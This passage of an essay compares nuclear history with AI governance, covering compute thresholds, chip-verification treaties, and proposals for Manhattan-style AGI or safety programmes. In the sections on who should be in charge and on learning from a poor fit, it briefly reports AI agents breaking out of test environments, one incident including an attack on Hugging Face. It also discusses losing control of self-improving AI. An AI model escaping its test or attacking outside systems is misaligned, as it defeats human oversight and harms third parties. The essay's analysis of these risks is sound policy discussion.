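Barrett and Dannenberg did not tell the students that the game was about the climate, and they think their results apply to other shared dangers, such as overfishing or antibiotic resistance. The results would also apply to some dangers from technology. Suppose Teller and his colleagues had found that any bomb above 100 megatons would ignite the atmosphere. Every government would then have known the limit and had nothing to gain by building a bomb above it.

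Nobody in the Magdeburg experiment could gain by crossing the threshold first. Most races are different, because the point where the danger begins may also be where one side wins. If governments believe that an AI above a certain level of ability would escape everyone's control, stating that level precisely should help them stay below it. But if they believe that the same AI would give its owner a decisive advantage, they may race to reach that level. The experiment can't show which belief would prevail.

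The ten players were also equals, whereas a limit on a real technology usually constrains some countries more than others, and one that freezes everyone's position favours the leader. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues draw this lesson from the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to preserve American dominance. The players were also students who played once for a few euros, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how governments act when they think their survival is at stake.

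Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm in the experiment, but even the smallest possible loss, €10, was twice what a player could save by leaving out the expensive chips. People who doubt that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe put the smallest loss at or near zero, and the experiment did not test a range that included zero. AI rivals may therefore still need to agree on how bad a disaster would be before they can agree on limits.

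### Computation as a legal threshold

For AI, lawmakers have settled on thresholds measured in training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP. So did President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

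None of these laws forbids anyone to train a model above the threshold. Like a significant quantity, the figure decides which cases deserve attention.

Compute is a practical measure for setting limits because developers can calculate it before they start training, and outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they run. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore need about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, housed in a large building that uses a lot of power.

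The main criticism is that compute measures what goes into a model, not what it can do. In 2024 Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. A small model trained on dangerous biological data may be riskier than a much larger one that translates novels. The laws also leave out most of the computation that reasoning models use when answering.

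Compute thresholds also become outdated. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 10²⁵ in fifteen months. The IAEA, by contrast, has used the same figure for plutonium for decades.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI policy, replied to such criticism in 2024 that compute should serve only as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination. Tests of what those models can do should then determine the stricter rules. This is a good defence of the European law, which also lets the Commission change the threshold and designate models that fall below it. But the real limit then depends on tests of ability, which are much harder to agree on than a count of operations.

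The IAEA set its safeguards figure at 8 kilograms of plutonium because the theory of fission shows roughly how much a bomb needs. No comparable theory shows that AI models become dangerous at 10²⁵ FLOP. Lawmakers chose that figure to cover the largest models of the time. Rivals can use it to check whether a promise is being kept, but it gives them no reason to stop there, unlike the known threshold in Barrett and Dannenberg's game.

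### Treaties that would count chips

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In many of them, advanced chips are the counterpart to fissile material. Under Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal, "Chips for Peace", member states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits and withhold chips from nonmembers. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend similar pressure when a threshold is uncertain. They point to the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that didn't join.

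*Silicon Sovereigns (2025)* describes nuclear energy as "a well-defined set of techniques using specific materials". AI chips are specific enough to count, but they can do many kinds of work, so inspectors would also have to find out what each one had been doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips occasionally save a copy of the parameters of the model they were training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the training run, and they would repeat parts of the run to check whether it produced the saved copies.

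Even then, inspectors would have to find nearly all the chips. If the world had ten million H100s, they would need to account for about 99.7% of them to rule out a hidden cluster of 32,000. The task gets harder as the limit gets lower, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about 320 chips for 90 days, few enough to fit in an ordinary commercial building.

That lower figure comes from a draft treaty published in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the level at which the European law imposes special duties, and monitor much smaller runs. It would also restrict research into better training methods, because such methods would soon make the ceiling meaningless. This restriction is consistent with the ceiling, but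 it gives up much of the benefit of having a number, because inspectors can count chips in a building far more easily than they can detect banned research.

Other proposals rely on threats. Hatz summarises "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", an idea from Hendrycks and colleagues in which states refrain from a bid for superintelligence because rivals could sabotage the data centres it needs. This resembles the American calls in the 1940s to bomb Soviet atomic plants, and it requires governments to decide when to strike. An air force in 1948 could at least have asked whether a plant was making plutonium. Without an agreed measure of how close a project is to superintelligence, a government might attack an ordinary data centre or wait until it was too late.

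Zaidi and Dafoe argue that once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security, so it can accept a ceiling on their number. But they see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. A ceiling on compute would therefore require governments to give up something they still want, however precisely the ceiling is defined.

The United States and China have found it easier to agree on a principle. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment required both countries to give up little, since neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine. It contains no quantity to measure, and neither government gave the other a way to check it.

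## Does the Manhattan Project analogy hold for AI?

The Manhattan Project is a poor model for building AGI because its leaders had a clear goal and a sound theory, while AI developers have neither. It is a more useful model for controlling a dangerous technology. Politicians also use its name for programmes that have little in common with it.

### Who invokes it, and for what

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as War on the Rocks quotes it. The commission wanted Congress to give leading AI and data-centre companies multiyear contracts, and the Defense Department to give their equipment top priority.

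Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had forecast a more drastic project five months earlier. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He based his timing partly on the history of the atomic bomb. American officials gave Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his early research and ignored a British report for months in 1941, but they acted once most of the relevant scientists thought a bomb was close.

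The Trump administration uses the comparison most often. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a post in which his department called AI "the next Manhattan Project". That November, President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which officials described as comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, according to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026).

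The Genesis Mission uses AI to speed up research in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing, and is not an attempt to build AGI. In July 2026 the Energy Department chose 278 projects, 168 of them led by universities, from more than 5,000 applications. Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, as Stan reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026). Even if they spent it all in one year, it would be about 4% of what the US would have to spend in a year today to match the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy.

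The Genesis Mission also lacks the money and haste of a crash programme. In FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, the mission's director, Darío Gil, calls it "a decade-long endeavor" and says it is "limited by funding". Both houses of Congress had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office.

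On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allowed. The same order directs the administration to propose a federal definition of the new term, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. On 4 October, he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports.

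The Super Intelligence Force will not function as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* Its members have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that they will review how the government learns of breaches and other incidents, and recommend better responses under existing powers. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November, mainly to coordinate law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. By late November the American government had not announced a programme to build AGI itself.

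### What a crash programme would need

A state crash programme for AGI makes sense if rivals are pursuing the same goal, someone knows how to reach it, a lack of money is what holds developers back, the state can gather the talent, and the winner can keep its lead. Martin and Halina examined several of these conditions in 2019, when they listed five differences between AI and the Manhattan Project. Some of those differences describe AI today better than others do.

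Martin and Halina's objection that nobody agrees how to recognise AGI still holds. Trump has promised that America will lead in "Super Intelligence", but his officials have not yet defined it. Developers can usually tell whether a narrower system works, such as one for facial recognition or missile guidance. But Martin and Halina point out that such systems are many separate projects with no common goal, and that description also fits the 278 Genesis awards.

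Supporters of a crash programme could answer that the finish line is military dominance, whether or not the system that provides it is called AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that dominance might come from tracking every nuclear submarine, finding all of an enemy's mobile missile launchers, or destroying its infrastructure with a cyberweapon. These goals are much better specified than AGI, so a government that wanted one could fund it directly. But Aschenbrenner wants superintelligence because it could produce many new weapons, including some nobody has imagined, and a programme with that aim would again lack a test for success.

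Martin and Halina thought crash funding would be riskier for AI than for the bomb because nobody understood the principles behind intelligence. Nobody understands them now either, but developers have still made rapid progress through experiment and more computation, so this difference from the bomb has mattered less than one would have expected in 2019. It would matter a great deal if current methods stopped improving, because a project's scientists would have no theory to help them decide what to try next.

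In 2019 Martin and Halina put the Manhattan Project's cost at about $30 billion in current money and thought that AI might receive that much worldwide over several decades. Alphabet alone now plans to spend that amount on buildings and equipment about every two months. AI no longer lacks funding on that scale, but this weakens the case for a state programme because companies no longer need a government to pay. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, had already noted that AI's main developers, intellectual property and investment were all private. A government could still help by pooling the companies' chips and approving power plants faster.

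Many of Europe's leading physicists moved to the United States in the 1930s, and during the war the government could bring almost all the relevant experts into one secret project. Martin and Halina doubted that a modern state could do the same with AI researchers who work for competing companies, and this difference still largely holds. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a large fraction of the top researchers in a US AI project would have to be Chinese nationals. The Manhattan Project also employed many foreigners, but many of them had fled the enemy, whereas a Chinese researcher might well refuse to help the United States dominate China.

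The government could instead leave researchers where they are and contract with the companies that employ them, as the commission suggested. That would be easier, but it would preserve the rivalry that a single project is supposed to end.

The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs for only four years, and leading AI developers now match one another within months. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord expects the main ideas behind powerful AI to leak about as fast as the secrets of Los Alamos did, which would keep rivals close behind.

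Aschenbrenner agrees that the companies cannot protect their secrets, and concludes that only a government could. He also thinks that a lead of a few months could be decisive, because AI may soon speed up its own development. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a tenfold increase in the speed of research. If a developer four months ahead of its rival reached that speed first, it would make 40 months' worth of progress at the old pace before the rival reached the same speed four months later. The gap in ability between them would then be ten times as large as before.

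If AI only doubles the speed of research, which is roughly what METR found at Anthropic, the gap grows to eight months' worth of progress. That is much less likely to be decisive. A lasting lead therefore requires an acceleration well beyond anything yet measured, and security good enough to stop a rival from copying the model.

### Fear, and how rivals would respond

The last difference Martin and Halina identified between the Manhattan Project and AI was the fear of a Nazi bomb. In 2019 they thought that concerns about AI were not as great, and could hardly become so while AI lacked the bomb's specificity. They were only partly right. When Clayton took charge of the new force, he said that "the risk of not being first is high," although nobody has defined what the United States must be first to build. American officials reacted in much the same way to Japan's computer project in 1982. The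 German sprint for a bomb that the Allies feared never took place (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), so governments should check whether such fears are justified.

A crash programme could also create the rival it was meant to beat. Hendrycks and colleagues picture the commission's proposal as a compound in the American desert, full of chips the government has diverted from other uses. Satellites could easily see it, and an enemy could attack it. They argue that China would not wait for the United States either to achieve superintelligence and dictate terms or to lose control of it. The Manhattan Project was in less danger of attack because Germany knew little about it and the Soviet Union, which knew a great deal, was an ally.

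Hendrycks and colleagues added the desert compound to the commission's proposal, which mainly recommended contracts with companies. The companies' existing data centres are also visible and hard to defend, so a state project would not create that weakness. But it would come with a public declaration that the United States meant to take and keep the lead, and China might then decide that an attack was worth the risk.

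Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, opposes even a race that the United States would win. In his reply to the commission, he called it a "suicide race". He argues that a machine better than people at all mental work would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself, and that nobody knows how to control such a machine. He wants the country to build powerful AI tools for particular purposes instead.

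Aschenbrenner also regards control as an unsolved problem. He argues that a government well ahead of its rivals could "spend some" of its lead on safety before going further, whereas competing companies would rush on. He and Tegmark therefore disagree largely about whether anyone can build a lead long enough to allow for that safety work. Ord's argument about leaks supports Tegmark on this point.

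### Who should be in charge?

One argument for a state project does not depend on how well specified AGI is. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would be too powerful a weapon for any company's chief executive to command, and that only a democratic government has a suitable chain of command.

The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons has a similar worry but proposes a different remedy. Writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, she compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order, whereas the heads of AI companies answer to investors.

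Gibbons also compares the safeguards on the two technologies. The Defense Department aims for "surety", meaning that nuclear weapons stay safe, secure and under control, while AI companies make money by distributing their models as widely and quickly as possible. Her main example is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. She wants regulation that covers every developer, and thinks it may have to delay the release of the most capable models and strictly limit AI that improves itself.

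Regulation has a practical advantage because a government can start without defining AGI or taking over a laboratory. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulators could keep up if the situation changed every week. This is a serious objection, but he is not confident that a government project would cope either, so his argument supports faster public decisions more clearly than it supports public ownership.

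The Genesis Mission gives the government little of the control that two commentators want it to have. An article in the South China Morning Post argues that the American state owned the Manhattan Project outright, even though companies such as DuPont did much of the work, but is a "mere tenant" under Genesis. A legal commentary from CAFE makes the related complaint that the government has not yet settled the commercial terms with its private partners.

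Public ownership doesn't guarantee that a government will listen to the people who understand the technology. In the Franck Report of June 1945, a group of Chicago scientists urged the government not to use the bomb in war and predicted an arms race. The government used the bomb two months later. Martin and Halina consider this the one strong similarity between AI and the Manhattan Project. Success with either technology includes managing its consequences, and the people who build it may have little influence over that.

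### Apollo or the electrical grid

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) want the United States to lead in AGI but prefer the Apollo program as the model. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and devoted to a single use, whereas Apollo was public and civilian. They expect the advantage to go to the country that applies AI most effectively throughout its economy, and they reject the idea that AGI would be a "wonder weapon" that brings victory just by existing.

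They want the government to teach people to use AI, help small businesses adopt it, support technical methods that companies neglect, and expand the supply of electricity. They give two practical reasons for avoiding the Manhattan Project's approach. Secrecy would make the public distrust AI, much as nuclear power suffered from its association with weapons. And a contest to build data centres and power stations would favour China, which adds about five times as much electricity generation each year as America does.

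Many of these proposals are sensible, but Apollo is an odd name for them because the spread of AI through an economy has no equivalent of a Moon landing. A better precedent is the system of agricultural advisers that Mowery and colleagues recommended as a model for climate technology. Chessen and Martell want something similar for small businesses. They also hope that a peaceful, scientific programme would be less likely to provoke China, but Apollo was part of a race with the Soviet Union, and they list the military uses of its guidance and propulsion technology as a benefit.

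Martin and Halina suggest comparing AI to the electrical grid instead. The grid began in the private sector and grew piecemeal while people argued over its form and control, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. The comparison fits the way AI is spreading through existing businesses, and it doesn't require anyone to specify AGI. It is much less useful for understanding the danger that one company's most advanced model might cause a catastrophe, since no single power station of that era could have done so. People who worry mainly about that danger have good reason to keep studying nuclear history.

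### Learning from a poor fit

Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even when its two sides differ greatly. In the 43 works she reviewed, she found three uses of nuclear history that don't require AI to closely resemble a bomb:

- It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that writers can adapt to AI.
- It provides warnings about what is likely to fail.
- It makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because governments in 1946 seriously considered handing atomic energy to an international body.

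Warnings can depend on the differences between nuclear technology and AI. For example, many scholars have criticised the idea of an "IAEA for AI" because inspectors cannot count software as they count plutonium. That criticism has led some of them to study whether inspectors could count chips instead.

This is a fair defence of the research, but Hatz's method favoured it. She included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, and left out those that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case. Writers who found nothing useful in nuclear history were therefore less likely to appear in her review.

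Her defence also applies better to scholars than to politicians. A scholar may spend a whole paper on the differences, but an official who promises a new Manhattan Project usually wants people to think of its success. Martin and Halina complain that such comparisons gain undeserved authority from the original. The historian Adam Tooze argues in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that they also offer false comfort, because people who feel uncertain reach for a story whose ending they know, such as the nuclear arms race that the West survived. In his Chinese-language column for Caixin, *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), he adds that AI is unprecedented because a threat of such geopolitical importance came from private companies and grew out of the search engine and advertising business.

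A *Foreign Affairs* essay, available in Russian as Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, describes another difference. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki turned fear into political action, but nothing comparable has happened with AI. Reports that models had escaped from test environments alarmed Washington in 2026, but the incidents did no large-scale damage and are remote from most people's lives. According to the essay, they probably cannot sustain public pressure for oversight.

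The analogy may work best as a comparison between the people involved. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, asks why AI developers keep building a technology that many of them think might destroy civilisation. He searched Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for the scientists' reasons and found them eerily similar to those AI developers give today. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recommends the same book to his employees. This comparison assumes only that people under similar pressures reason in similar ways, which is more plausible than assuming that AGI resembles a bomb.

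### A crash programme for safety

Some people would keep the Manhattan Project's urgency but change the goal from building AGI to making it safe. In a 2023 *Politico* article, the economist Samuel Hammond called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety that would bring the leading companies together, build secure government data centres and fund alignment research.

OpenAI tried something similar on its own that July. It set up a team to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. To succeed, the team had to produce evidence that convinced other researchers the problem was solved. Its two leaders left the following May, and OpenAI broke up the team. One of the leaders complained that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The episode is a reason to doubt that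 companies will protect such a programme from commercial pressure, but it ended too soon to show whether money could have solved the problem.

A safety programme has an important advantage over a race to build AGI, because everyone is better off when rivals copy a safety method that works. In a race, a leaked discovery helps the other side. Sharing safety methods can still be difficult. Hatz describes a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information.

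Money could buy some parts of AI safety now. Hendrycks and colleagues list several well-defined tasks, such as fixing known weaknesses in AI companies' computer systems and updating chips so they report their location. A government could give contractors a deadline for these tasks and check the results. But each is part of a larger problem that is harder to specify. A company with no known weaknesses in its computers still has to guard against disloyal employees, and a country that can locate its chips still has to stop smugglers.

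Controlling AIs that design their own successors is much less well specified. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to keeping a large institution from drifting away from its mission, and deny that it is a puzzle with a single solution. They add that repeated large-scale tests of the later stages would risk disaster. Developers therefore could not safely rely on trial and error, which is largely how they have improved AI's abilities. Aschenbrenner also expects that neither the solutions nor even the problems will be fully clear beforehand.

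It is equally hard to tell whether a system is safe enough. Hendrycks and colleagues want the accepted risk of losing control to stay near three in a million, the limit that Arthur Compton reportedly set for the chance of igniting the atmosphere. AI researchers can adopt the same limit, but unlike the physicists, they cannot calculate whether a system meets it.

A government could therefore pay for the well-defined tasks immediately and treat the rest as basic research, giving modest grants to many teams and adding money when a method worked in tests. Bethe later described a similar course for the early hydrogen bomb programme. Ord's argument about leaks is a reason to start early, because a laboratory that put off its safety research until it was close to AGI might have very little time before rivals caught up. But the government should not promise to solve alignment by a certain date, because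 companies might plan to release AGI on that date even if the research had not succeeded.
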